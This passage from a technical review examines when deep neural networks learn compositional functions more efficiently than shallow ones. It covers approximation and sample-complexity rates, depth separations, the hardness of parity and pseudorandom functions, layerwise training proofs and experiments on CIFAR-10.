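The lower bound is for squared error. Schmidt-Hieber notes that for compositions of functions, the best rates for squared error and sup-norm error can differ by a power of $M$, so the $10^4$ examples do not guarantee a small error at every point.

### Logarithms and constants

The upper bound contains the factor $\log^3 M$, which is about 780 for $M = 10{,}000$ examples. Taken literally, the bound is useless at this sample size and would require about $7 \times 10^{12}$ examples to guarantee a squared error of 0.01. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the factor is probably an artefact of the proof.

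The constants also matter, since counting all seven nodes of the tree raises the estimate from 10,000 to 70,000 examples. The networks in the proofs are much larger than such estimates suggest. For a Lipschitz function of two variables and 10,000 examples, Schmidt-Hieber's construction allows up to 2.9 million non-zero weights per grid cell, though he made no attempt to keep the constants small. For sums of products of one-variable functions, the size of the function class in the theorem also includes a factor of $2^d$. The constant in front of the rate may therefore grow exponentially with $d$, even though the exponent doesn't depend on $d$.

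*Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"* (Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, 2023) changes the condition on the depth and some of the constants but leaves the rate the same.

### Other networks that reach the rate

Bauer and Kohler proved a similar result for smooth sigmoidal activations. In their model each constituent has at most $k$ inputs, and the innermost ones receive weighted sums of the original variables. The model was motivated by complex technical systems whose modules each depend on a few quantities. An earlier theorem covered only smoothness $m \le 1$. For $k = 5$ its rate is at best $M^{-2/7}$, or about $10^7$ examples for a squared error of 0.01. Bauer and Kohler allow any smoothness, and with $m = 5$ the rate is $M^{-2/3}$, or about 1,000 examples for the same $k$ and error.

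They also tested their networks on six artificial functions of seven or ten variables, using 100 or 200 noisy examples. Three of the functions were built from parts with few inputs. On these, networks with a matching sparse structure had a lower median error in 11 of 12 settings than nearest-neighbour averaging, radial basis functions, and fully connected networks of one, three and six hidden layers. On the ten-variable function with 200 examples, their error was six to seven times lower than the next best. But for a sum of one-variable functions, which is also compositional, fully connected networks with one hidden layer did better than the sparse networks in all four settings. For one of the compositional functions, the error fell like $M^{-1.28}$ between 100 and 560 examples. This is faster than the theory's rate can be, so samples of this size do not test the rate.

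Both theorems need sparse networks, but Kohler and Langer (2019) showed in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* that fully connected ReLU networks reach the same rate, with a factor of $\log^6 M$, if every constituent is at least Lipschitz. These networks can have about $\log M$ layers and a width of order $M^{k/(2(2m+k))}$, which is 10 for the tree and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. Alternatively, the width can stay fixed while the depth grows, though the fixed width in their proof is more than 50,000 units for two-input Lipschitz constituents.

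Deep networks of fixed width need only about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2m)}$ parameters to approximate a function of $d$ variables with smoothness $m$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$. This is the square root of the $\varepsilon^{-d/m}$ parameters needed when the parameters must depend continuously on the target. Using fewer parameters does not reduce the number of training examples required, because Stone's lower bound on that number applies to every method.

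The choice of activation makes little difference in this theory. Kohler and Langer, in their *Discussion* of Schmidt-Hieber's paper, show that a small sigmoidal network can approximate a ReLU to any accuracy, though its weights then have to be large. The network can also be fitted without least squares, which a single badly wrong label can ruin. Chen (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression Based on Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, limits the influence of every label by comparing candidate functions in pairs and counting how often each makes the observed label more likely. With fully connected networks, this method also reaches the best rate for compositional targets.

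### Wavelets do worse, but shallow networks may not

Some established methods cannot exploit composition. Schmidt-Hieber proved this for estimators that write the target as a sum of wavelets with fixed positions and scales. His example is $f(x) = h(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$, where $h$ is a function of one variable with smoothness $m \le 1$. The squared error of deep networks falls as $M^{-2m/(2m+1)}$ up to logarithms, while that of the wavelet estimators falls no faster than $M^{-2m/(2m+d)}$. With eight inputs and $m = 1$, a squared error of 0.01 requires about 1,000 examples for the networks and $10^{10}$ for the wavelet estimators.

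The wavelets fail because their grid follows the coordinate axes, while the target varies along the diagonal. The target therefore has many equally large wavelet coefficients, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. Each coefficient has to be estimated separately from the examples, with an error variance of at least $1/M$.

This separation is between networks and wavelets and does not depend on depth, because a shallow network can give every unit the weights $(1,\dots,1)$ and fit $h$ as a function of one variable. The figures of $10^{10}$ and $10^4$ examples compare two classes of targets, so they do not show that a shallow network needs $10^{10}$ examples when the target is a tree. Barron's bound for shallow networks also falls like $M^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithm, for targets with a finite constant $C$.

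### Two assumptions about the fit

The theorems assume that training finds a network with nearly the lowest possible training error in its class. Schmidt-Hieber measures how far training falls short of this by $\Delta_M$, the expected difference between the fitted network's training error and the lowest training error in the class. If $\Delta_M$ is much larger than the rate above, the excess risk is of the same order as $\Delta_M$. He does not estimate $\Delta_M$ for gradient descent, the usual training method.

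These results also assume that the effective number of parameters is smaller than the number of examples. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem allows more possible weights than examples, and he cites AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. But about 900 non-zero weights cannot in general reproduce 10,000 noisy labels, so the training error stays near the noise level. He writes that overfitting noisy regression data does not lead to good generalisation, and that sparsity or some other regularisation is essential. His theory therefore does not cover networks that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

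### Limiting the weights instead of their number

When a network has more parameters than examples, the estimation error $N/M$ exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco, Poggio and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the number of parameters with a measure of their size. This measure is the product of the Frobenius norms of all the layers, including the biases, and it must be at most a number $K$. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

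This product need not grow with the network's width. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2 computes $6\max(0,x)$, and so do 100 units with incoming weight 0.3 and outgoing weight 0.2. The wider network has 100 times as many parameters, but the norms of its two layers are still $\sqrt{100 \times 0.09} = 3$ and $\sqrt{100 \times 0.04} = 2$. Multiplying the norms also suits ReLU networks because scaling up one layer and scaling down the next by the same factor doesn't change the function or, if there are no biases, the product.

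Huang and colleagues bound the estimation error using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Each training input $x_j$ is given a sign $s_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss, and the Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest average of $s_j f(x_j)$ that any function $f$ in the class achieves. If the functions take values between $-1$ and $1$, the complexity is 1 for a class that can match every pattern of signs and 0 for a class with a single function. A low value implies that training error and expected loss are close for every function in the class. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem of Golowich and others that bounds the complexity of networks with norm product $K$ by a constant times $K/\sqrt{M}$, whatever their width.

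### The approximation rate and the balance

The norm limit makes approximation harder. Suppose the graph has $H$ levels, and every constituent has $k$ inputs and $m \ge 1$ derivatives. Huang and colleagues construct a ReLU network with

$$D = 2H\lceil\log_2(k+m-1)\rceil + 2H$$

hidden layers and norm product at most $K$ whose sup-norm error is at most of order

$$K^{-\frac{2m}{2H + (D+H)k}} .$$

The width must exceed a power of $K$ but has no upper limit. For the eight-variable tree with $m = 1$, there are $H = 3$ levels and $D = 12$ hidden layers, so the error is of order $K^{-2/36}$ and its square is of order $K^{-1/9}$. Halving the squared error requires multiplying $K$ by $2^9 = 512$.

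Increasing $K$ reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error. Setting

$$K^{-1/9} = \frac{K}{\sqrt{M}}$$

gives $K = M^{0.45}$ and an excess risk of order $M^{-0.05}$. A squared error of 0.01 then takes $M = 10^{40}$ examples and $K = 10^{18}$. That value of $K$ is less extreme than it looks, since the network has 13 weight matrices and a Frobenius norm of about 24 for each gives a product of $10^{18}$.

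The table compares the best possible rates with the norm-based ones for Lipschitz constituents and eight inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Best possible rate | Examples for squared error 0.01 | Norm-based rate | Examples for squared error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function | $M^{-1/5}$ | $10^{10}$ | $M^{-1/39}$ | $10^{78}$ |
| Binary tree | $M^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ | $M^{-1/20}$ | $10^{40}$ |
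| Function of the sum of the inputs | $M^{-2/3}$ | $10^3$ | $M^{-1/7}$ | $10^{14}$ |

Composition still greatly improves the norm-based rates, but none of them is useful for realistic amounts of data. If the tree's values are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, always predicting 0 has an excess risk of one third. The norm-based rate falls below that only with more than three billion examples.

The rates of Huang and colleagues formally avoid the curse of dimensionality, as they claim. For a binary tree with $d$ inputs, the norm-based rate is $M^{-1/(6\log_2 d + 2)}$, so the number of examples needed for a fixed accuracy grows polynomially with $d$. But for a squared error of 0.01 the polynomial has degree about 40, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the number of examples by $10^{12}$.

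Most of the loss comes from the approximation rate. The parameter-counting proofs have an estimation error of $N/M$, which falls faster with $M$ than $K/\sqrt{M}$. Huang and colleagues suggest that refined techniques might give faster rates for deep norm-constrained networks, but this is largely an open problem. Even if the estimation error were as small as $K^2/M$, balancing the two errors would give $M^{-1/19}$ instead of $M^{-1/20}$, and the tree would still need about $10^{38}$ examples. A substantial improvement would need networks that approximate the target with much smaller weights.

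The theorem covers networks with more parameters than examples, but not those that fit noisy labels exactly. Its proof bounds the difference between training error and expected loss for every network with norm product at most $K$. If the noise has variance 0.25, every network's expected loss is at least 0.25, so when this difference is small, no network in the class has a training error much below 0.25. Huang and colleagues suggest idealising ordinary training as picking the exact fit with the smallest norm product, but they leave the error of that fit as an open problem.

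They also state that neither their approximation bound nor their estimation bound is known to be sharp. For the binary tree, Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound rules out any rate faster than $M^{-1/2}$, so the true rate for norm-constrained networks could lie between $M^{-1/20}$ and $M^{-1/2}$.

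## Whether gradient training finds the compositional solution

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem assumes that training finds a nearly best fit, and most depth separations do not involve training. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates this direction from a small batch of examples at each step. For some compositional targets, gradient training fails even though a small network with the right parameters exists.

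### Circuits that no efficient method can learn

Every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, so a limit on learning small circuits is also a limit on learning compositional functions. *Position* takes such a limit from Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, who showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions. Their construction assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography rests on this unproven assumption. A short secret key selects one function from a very large family. Anyone with the key can compute the function with a small circuit, but without it no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the outputs from random bits. A learner that predicted new outputs better than chance could distinguish them, so no efficient learner can make such predictions, whatever kind of model it uses.

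The examples contain enough information to identify the key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is a single bit. Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after about 150 examples only the true key is likely to be left. But finding it may mean trying $3.4\times10^{38}$ keys, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. Theorems about sample size do not cover this computing time.

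This worst-case result shows that some small circuits are unlearnable, so learnable targets must have some structure beyond compositional sparsity. It does not show that practical tasks such as recognising photographs are as hard as breaking a cipher.

### Parity and the missing gradient

Parity shows how gradient training in particular can fail. If we write bits as $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Suppose the target is the product of 10 of 30 inputs, and the learner doesn't know which 10. A small shallow network can represent this target, as it can the parity of eight bits, so the difficulty comes from the 30,045,015 possible sets rather than from a lack of depth.

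Let $P$ be the network, $f$ the target, $\theta$ one of the parameters and $g = \partial P/\partial\theta$. For squared loss,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\,(P-f)^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}[P\,g] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,g].$$

Only the last term depends on the target, and it measures the correlation between the target and $g$. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with $g$ add up to at most $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. For a typical one of the 30 million sets, the correlation is at most about 1/5,500 of the size of $g$. For parities of 50 out of 100 inputs, there are about $10^{29}$ sets, and this bound falls to about $3\times10^{-15}$ of the size of $g$. The gradient is then practically the same whichever set produced the labels. An average over $M$ examples has a random error of order $1/\sqrt{M}$, so detecting the difference takes about $10^{29}$ examples.

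A method that does not rely on averages avoids this problem. With bits written as 0 and 1, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown set. About 110 random examples almost always determine the 100 unknowns, and a computer can solve the equations immediately.

### Why something simpler must already do partly well

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, found the same kind of failure for functions that do need depth. Their construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on, leaving $2^\ell$ intervals after $\ell$ rounds. Positive examples come from these intervals and negative examples from the gaps. A deep network can classify them with $2\ell+1$ layers of at most ten units, because each stage folds the intervals onto one another, much as Telgarsky's tent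 map does. A shallow network needs a number of units exponential in $\ell$.

Suppose there are 50 rounds and all the negative examples come from the gaps removed in the last one. A network with 101 layers could classify every example correctly. Suppose such a network has 100 units per layer and random initial weights. All the examples lie in the intervals left after 49 rounds, whose total length is about two billionths. With probability above 99%, none of the network's kinks falls inside these intervals, so the network is linear on each one. In each interval, the positive examples fill the two outer thirds and the negative ones fill the middle third, so both groups average to the midpoint. Their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero, and the network misclassifies half of the examples.

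If many negative examples lie in the large early gaps instead, a small shallow network can classify those correctly, and the gradient of the deep network is not zero. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this with 50,000 training examples on a two-dimensional version of the set, built in five rounds. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, wide five-layer networks had almost no error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply when most of the negative examples lay in the finest gaps. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the placement of negative examples made no difference to wide networks, perhaps because five rounds produce too few pieces to be difficult. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient training of a deep network fails whenever the error of shallow networks is exponentially close to that of guessing.

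Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Their argument uses the term $\mathbb{E}[f\,g]$ in the gradient. Near a standard random initialisation, $g$ changes at a moderate rate with the input, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If no such network correlates with the target $f$, then $g$ doesn't either. The parameters therefore hardly move, and the same reasoning applies to the next step, so the loss has barely changed after polynomially many steps. A version of Telgarsky's sawtooth with labels $+1$ and $-1$ is a target of this kind, so gradient descent cannot learn it, even with a deep network that could represent it exactly.

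The condition is weak, since the simpler network only has to do slightly better than a trivial guess. But the theorem allows that network a width exponential in the number of inputs, so it is informative only for extremely steep targets of few variables. It covers exact gradients, with or without added noise, but not SGD on small batches. Malach and colleagues cite a proof that SGD with one example per step can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm, though Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, note that such proofs need networks designed for the purpose. The theorem also does not cover the targets of Eldan and Shamir or of Daniely, because shallow networks seem able to partly approximate them.

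### Staircase functions

Abbe and colleagues identified a class of targets in which the easy parts lead to the hard ones. Their basic example is

$$S_{10}(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

A five-layer ReLU network with 30 inputs and width 40, trained with ordinary SGD, learned $S_{10}$ almost perfectly. When trained with the same settings on only the last product, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$, it learned nothing. During the successful run, the network's correlations with the ten products rose one after another, starting with the shortest.

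A learner that has already learned $x_1x_2$ can find $x_1x_2x_3$ by testing the 28 products of $x_1x_2$ with one more input. Learning the whole staircase this way takes at most $30+29+\dots+21 = 255$ tests, compared with 30 million for finding the ten-input product directly.

A sum of products has the staircase property if each product of two or more inputs contains another product from the sum that is shorter by one input. Abbe and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn such targets in time and with a number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of products and the spread of the coefficients. Their proof uses a network with squaring units and sparse random connections, trained one layer at a time and one unit at a time within each layer. They conjectured that gradient descent on similarly uniform networks cannot learn a staircase whose shorter products have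 been removed.

This does not prove an advantage of depth. A shallow network can represent $S_{10}$ with about 55 ReLU units, since a product of $j$ inputs needs only $j$ units and a constant.

### Two hidden layers against one

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, gave what they believed was the first depth separation that covers training. The target function equals 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside. Their stronger network has one hidden layer and a final nonlinearity that clips its output to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights stay random, and gradient descent trains only the output weights. They proved that this network learns the ball to any accuracy with polynomially many units, examples and steps. For certain heavy-tailed inputs of dimension $d$, a network without the final nonlinearity cannot get its mean squared error below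 a constant times $d^{-4}$ unless the training time is exponential in $d$. At $d = 100$, $d^{-4}$ is $10^{-8}$, so this bound rules out only very small errors. For a second input distribution, gradient descent on the shallow network cannot get the error below a constant in reasonable time.

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples training needs when the target has two stages. Suppose each example has 10,000 normally distributed inputs. The target projects them onto 100 unknown directions, applies a cubic polynomial to each projection and adds up the results to get a single number $h$. It then outputs $\tanh h$. The table gives the orders of magnitude that the analysis predicts.

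| Learner | Examples to beat guessing | Examples to go beyond a cubic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, with fixed features | $10^8$ | more than $10^{12}$ |
| Shallow network | $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Two hidden layers | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |

A shallow network can find the 100 directions from about $10{,}000\times100$ examples. It then has to fit $\tanh h$ as a function of 100 variables. The next part of that function has degree 6, and learning it takes $100^6 = 10^{12}$ examples. A network with two hidden layers can learn $h$ in its second hidden layer, so only a function of one variable remains. The first layer reduces the dimension from 10,000 to 100, and the second reduces it to 1.

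The theorem covers the network with two hidden layers, while the figures for the shallow network rest partly on a heuristic argument. The proof assumes that the layers are trained in turn on fresh examples and that the second hidden layer is updated in a single large step. It also requires the target to have low-degree components, and Dandi and colleagues show that a parity of three hidden features violates this condition. For deeper networks, they prove only that one layer learns its feature if the layers below have already learned theirs perfectly. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) replaces gradient training with an explicit estimation step for each layer, to study how features emerge separately from the difficulties of optimisation.

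### Random hierarchies

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for networks of any depth. In a random hierarchy model, a label produces a group of $s$ symbols, each of these produces $s$ more, and so on for $H$ levels. Each symbol has $q$ rules for what it can produce, and one is chosen at random. The learner sees only the $s^H$ symbols at the bottom and must recover the label. The proof assumes that no group of symbols can come from two different parents, so the input determines the label.

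Training requires about $q^H$ examples, up to smaller factors. With $s = 2$, $q = 4$ and $H = 5$ levels, the input has 32 symbols and $q^H$ is 1,024. Experiments and heuristic arguments suggest that shallow networks need about $q^{s^H}$ examples, or $2\times10^{19}$ in this case, but nobody has proved this.

The learner is a convolutional network with one layer per level and windows of $s$ symbols. Training starts with the bottom layer, which learns to predict the label directly from its first window by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Two groups with the same parent give the same label probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same output. Groups with different parents usually give different probabilities, unless the rules are chosen to prevent it. The output can therefore stand in for the parent symbol, which the training data never contain. The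 next layer is trained the same way, with these outputs as its input.

From this proof Ren, Dandi and colleagues draw three conditions under which training one layer at a time works:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts.
- The signal from the label is clean, so that a lower layer doesn't overfit what only higher layers can explain.
- Fitting the signal gives the lower layer features that later layers can use.

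They present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Parity fails the first condition because no smaller part of the product correlates with the label. The proof also assumes that the network's windows match the tree, so the learner does not have to discover the tree.

### Constant depth against logarithmic depth

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, paired a training guarantee for deep networks with a lower bound for networks of any constant depth. For eight inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, their target is

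$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8) + x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big].$$

The mean square of $f$ is 1, and each of the three levels contributes a third of it. For $d = 2^\ell$ inputs there are $\ell$ levels and $d-1$ products. The general class allows any pairing of inputs, and of partial products, at each level.

A polynomial of degree below $\sqrt d$ is uncorrelated with every product of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs. These long products account for at least a third of the target's mean square, so the polynomial's mean squared error is at least 1/3. The remaining step is to show that a constant-depth network is close to a low-degree polynomial.

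For random inputs and a weight vector $w$ of length 1, $w\cdot x$ lies outside the range from $-5$ to 5 less than once in 100,000 times, whatever the input dimension $d$. A polynomial that matches $\tanh$ on this range therefore matches the unit $\tanh(w\cdot x)$ on nearly every input, and its degree does not have to grow with $d$. To keep the whole network's error small, the range has to widen slowly as $d$ grows, and the degree rises like a power of $\log d$. Degrees multiply across successive layers, so two layers of degree 20 give degree 400. With a constant number of layers, the total degree is still a power of $\log d$, which is eventually far below $\sqrt d$. With $\log_2 d$ layers, even degree 2 per layer gives degree $d$.

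Rare inputs complicate the argument because a high-degree polynomial can take very large values outside its input range. Ren, Wang and Lee choose these ranges backwards from the last layer, making each wide enough that the later polynomials cannot turn a rare event into a large average error.

The lower bound needs several assumptions:

- The width is polynomial in $d$.
- No weight matrix stretches a vector by more than $d^{c}$, where $c$ is a very small constant that depends on the depth, and the output weights form a vector of length at most 1.
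- The activations are smooth, with limited slope and curvature. Tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) qualify, but the ReLU does not, because of its corner.

Under these assumptions, the root-mean-square error is at least 1/4 for all sufficiently large $d$.

The theorem depends on these limits on weights and activations. A shallow ReLU network can compute the eight-input target exactly with 24 units and a constant, because each product of $j$ inputs takes $j$ units. For $d$ inputs it needs only about $d\log_2 d$ units. But its largest product requires a weight matrix that stretches some vectors by a factor of about $d/2$, and for one hidden layer the theorem applies only when this factor is less than $d^{1/512}$, which is 1.03 for a million inputs. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage of depth only for smooth networks with small weights. The bound is also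 asymptotic. Ignoring constants, the degree for one hidden layer is $(\log d)^{12}$, which is smaller than $\sqrt d$ only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{49}$. The true degree may be much lower.

*Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves exponential gaps between fixed depths for ReLU networks, but only for approximation.

Each layer of the deep network forms all products of at most two values from the original inputs and the previous layer's outputs. Layerwise coordinate descent then chooses which products to keep. It trains one layer at a time, using fresh examples for each, and one weight at a time within the layer. Each weight starts at zero, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between the target and the weighted sum of the layer's products. The procedure then resets weights below a threshold to zero.

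With eight inputs, the first layer tests 28 pairwise products. It keeps only $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$, $x_5x_6$ and $x_7x_8$, because only these correlate with the target. The second layer multiplies pairs of its 12 inputs, which are the original eight and these four products. It also keeps $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and $(x_5x_6)(x_7x_8)$, which correlate with the target. The third layer multiplies these two to get the product of all eight inputs.

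The second layer can form $x_1x_2$ in more than one way, for instance from the original inputs or by copying the first layer's output. Once one weight has fitted this term, the other has nothing left to fit and stays at zero. Otherwise the number of duplicates would grow from layer to layer and fill the network.

For eight inputs this saves little, since there are only 256 possible products. For 1,024 inputs, each layer tests about two million candidates out of $10^{308}$. If the target were only the product of all the inputs, no pair would correlate with it, and training would stop at the first layer with every weight at zero.

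Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network with $\log_2 d + 1$ layers reaches any desired accuracy with polynomially many examples and steps. Their bound on the number of examples per layer grows roughly like $d^{10}$. For $d = 8$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is more than 40 billion, ignoring its constants and logarithm, although there are only 256 different inputs. They also show how to convert the trained network into an ordinary one with two extra layers that meets the same limits on weights and activations as the constant-depth networks.

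### Learning from intermediate steps

Training is much easier if the data include the values of the inner functions. In the earlier problem of learning the parity of an unknown subset of 30 input bits, suppose each example also lists the running parity after every bit. When a bit is 1, the running parity changes at that bit if and only if the bit belongs to the subset. Ten random examples are then enough to identify the whole subset with a probability of about 97%.

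*Position* generalises this to any efficiently computable function, which is learnable if there are training data for each constituent function in one of its sparse decompositions. Even pseudorandom functions are then learnable. Each gate of a circuit that computes such a function is a table with four rows, and in a circuit of 10,000 gates a learner can find the two inputs of a gate by testing at most about 50 million pairs. This doesn't contradict Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, because the intermediate values in the training data reveal the secret. *Position* also cites a 2023 theorem by Malach on models that predict the next word or symbol of a text. For every efficiently computable function, there is a data set from which even a linear model of this kind can learn to approximate it.

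In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture in *Position* that this works because each step is a simple function of a few earlier words, so the model can learn it separately. They suggest that ordinary text contains many such steps.

The argument depends on someone having supplied the right steps. Worked arithmetic and written proofs contain them, but a photograph labelled "cat" does not. Recording the value of every constituent function generally requires already having an algorithm for the task. Errors also accumulate. If each step is independently right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. Danhofer and colleagues leave open how much intermediate supervision is enough. They cite a 2025 analysis in which a language model, asked for the capital of the state containing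 Dallas, internally represented Texas before answering Austin. This shows that a trained model can use an intermediate result, but not that written-out steps in its training data were the cause.

### Standard end-to-end training

The proofs avoid the situation in ordinary training, where every layer changes at once and the lower layers receive their gradients through upper layers that are still mostly random.

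| Result | Training in the proof | Limit for the shallower learner |
|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | one layer and one unit at a time | none given |
| Safran and Lee | output weights only | proved for special input distributions |
| Dandi and colleagues | one layer at a time | partly heuristic |
| Ren, Dandi and colleagues | one layer at a time, each fitted to the label | conjectured |
| Ren, Wang and Lee | one layer and one weight at a time | proved for smooth networks with small weights |

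The best evidence that the same mechanism operates in ordinary training comes from simulations. Dandi and colleagues used standard backpropagation to train all layers of a network with two hidden layers at once, on a target like the one above. The error was similar to the error from training one layer at a time, and the network began to find the hidden features with about the predicted number of examples. Abbe and colleagues also trained all layers with ordinary SGD in their $S_{10}$ experiment. Both experiments used small artificial problems.

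Ren, Wang and Lee name end-to-end gradient training of genuinely deep networks as an open problem. Some questions remain open even for a single hidden layer. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) proves that a network that learns its features can have a computational advantage over any fixed set of features, whatever the input distribution. One gradient step on the hidden layer is enough in its construction, but it is unknown whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve the same. *Position* also cites work in which using the same examples more than once changes how many examples training needs.

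Training one layer at a time is not always a simplified version of joint training. Ren, Dandi and colleagues cite a case where it fails because errors in the lower layers grow from layer to layer. A specialised method that keeps correcting the lower layers succeeds in the same case. Joint training might therefore learn some targets that these proofs do not cover.

The positive results in the table also assume noise-free labels. They help explain how a deep network can find the parts of a compositional target, but not why a network that has also fitted the noise in its training labels still predicts well.

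## Experiments that compare trained shallow and deep networks

Most proofs about gradient training cover procedures that train one layer at a time, but experiments can train all layers at once, as practitioners do. Experiments can also test three expectations from the theory. Depth should help if the target is compositional and the network's wiring fits the target's graph. Locality should matter more than weight sharing. The number of training examples needed should depend mainly on how many inputs each constituent function has, and much less on the total number of inputs.

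### Small networks on a binary tree

Poggio and colleagues added experiments to their 2017 review as a "sanity check" on the theorems. The targets were functions of four variables of the form $h_2(h_{11}(x_1,x_2),\,h_{12}(x_3,x_4))$, some built from only one or two ReLU units per node. They trained a shallow network and a binary-tree network with equal numbers of parameters on 60,000 examples, using squared error. For each network they ran 200 random searches over settings such as step size and batch size, and reported the result with the lowest training error. They present the results as evidence that deep networks have an advantage.

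This comparison does not test the rates in the theorems. With Lipschitz constituents and four inputs, doubling the number of units should divide the error bound by about 1.2 for the shallow network and 1.4 for the tree. Testing this would require measuring the error at many sizes and comparing how fast it falls for each network. A target with one or two ReLU units per node is also an easy case for the tree, which can represent it exactly with the same few units. The reported errors are averages over the training data instead of sup-norm errors, and they include any error that arises because training did not find the best fit. The tree also shared parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locality.

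### Locality and weight sharing on photographs

Another experiment in the review separates the effects of locality and weight sharing. It uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks with 3-by-3-pixel windows, one with weight sharing and one without. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks with one and four hidden layers of 512 units.

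Both convolutional networks, one with weight sharing and one without, clearly beat both fully connected networks, and they had fewer parameters. If the image borders are padded, as is usual, the layer sizes give about 100,000 parameters with weight sharing and a million without, compared with 1.6 million and 2.4 million for the fully connected networks. Locality therefore helped even without weight sharing, and adding layers to a fully connected network did not make up for its lack of locality.

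This result agrees with the theory's emphasis on locality, although it comes from one data set and one size of network. Poggio and colleagues did not vary the number of training images. Weight sharing should help most when images are scarce, because the same weights are trained on every position in an image.

### Scrambled images and simpler tasks

Deza, Liao, Poggio and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested more directly whether the advantage depends on the task. They used CIFAR-10 images for three tasks: recognising the object, classifying a texture made from the image, and estimating the image's average colour. They also scrambled the images to different degrees, rearranging the pixels of every training and test image in the same way at each degree.

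The main network was VGG11, a standard deep convolutional network. The others included a shallow network with 10,000 hidden units and two fully connected networks, one shallow and one with seven layers, that each had as many parameters as VGG11. VGG11 recognised objects best on intact images. Its lead shrank as the scrambling increased, and on fully scrambled images it did no better than the two fully connected networks of its size. A tiny convolutional network with about 6,000 parameters roughly matched the fully connected networks on intact images, although the 10,000-unit network has about 31 million parameters.

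Scrambling only renames the inputs, so the target is still as compositional as before and its graph has the same number of arrows into each node, but the network's windows no longer match that graph. The experiment is thus a practical version of the target $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, where a network that pairs the wrong variables fails. A fully connected network contains every possible graph and is unaffected by scrambling, but training it on 50,000 images evidently did not find the useful graph.

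On textures, the convolutional networks were only slightly better, and scrambling had little effect on any network. This is a little odd, because Deza and colleagues describe texture as a function of local features, which scrambling should destroy. Perhaps the networks relied on colour, which survives scrambling.

The average colour is a weighted sum of the pixels, so computing it requires no hidden layer. On this task the wide shallow network had the lowest error, and the seven-layer fully connected network did worse. Approximation theory explains why depth brings no advantage on a sum, but not why it should hurt. A deep network can also compute a sum, so the difference presumably comes from training. Deza and colleagues call the advantage on object recognition exponential, but a comparison of a few networks of fixed size cannot establish that.

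### How many examples a random hierarchy requires

Artificial data makes it easier to study how many examples a network needs. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose. In this model, a label generates the input through $H$ levels, and at each level one of $q$ random rules turns each symbol into $s$ new ones. Ren, Dandi and colleagues later proved that layer-by-layer training can learn this model.

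These data rule out several rival explanations for success. The label depends on every input symbol, and changing one symbol can change the label, so the target is not smooth. In some settings every possible sequence of symbols is a valid input, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface.
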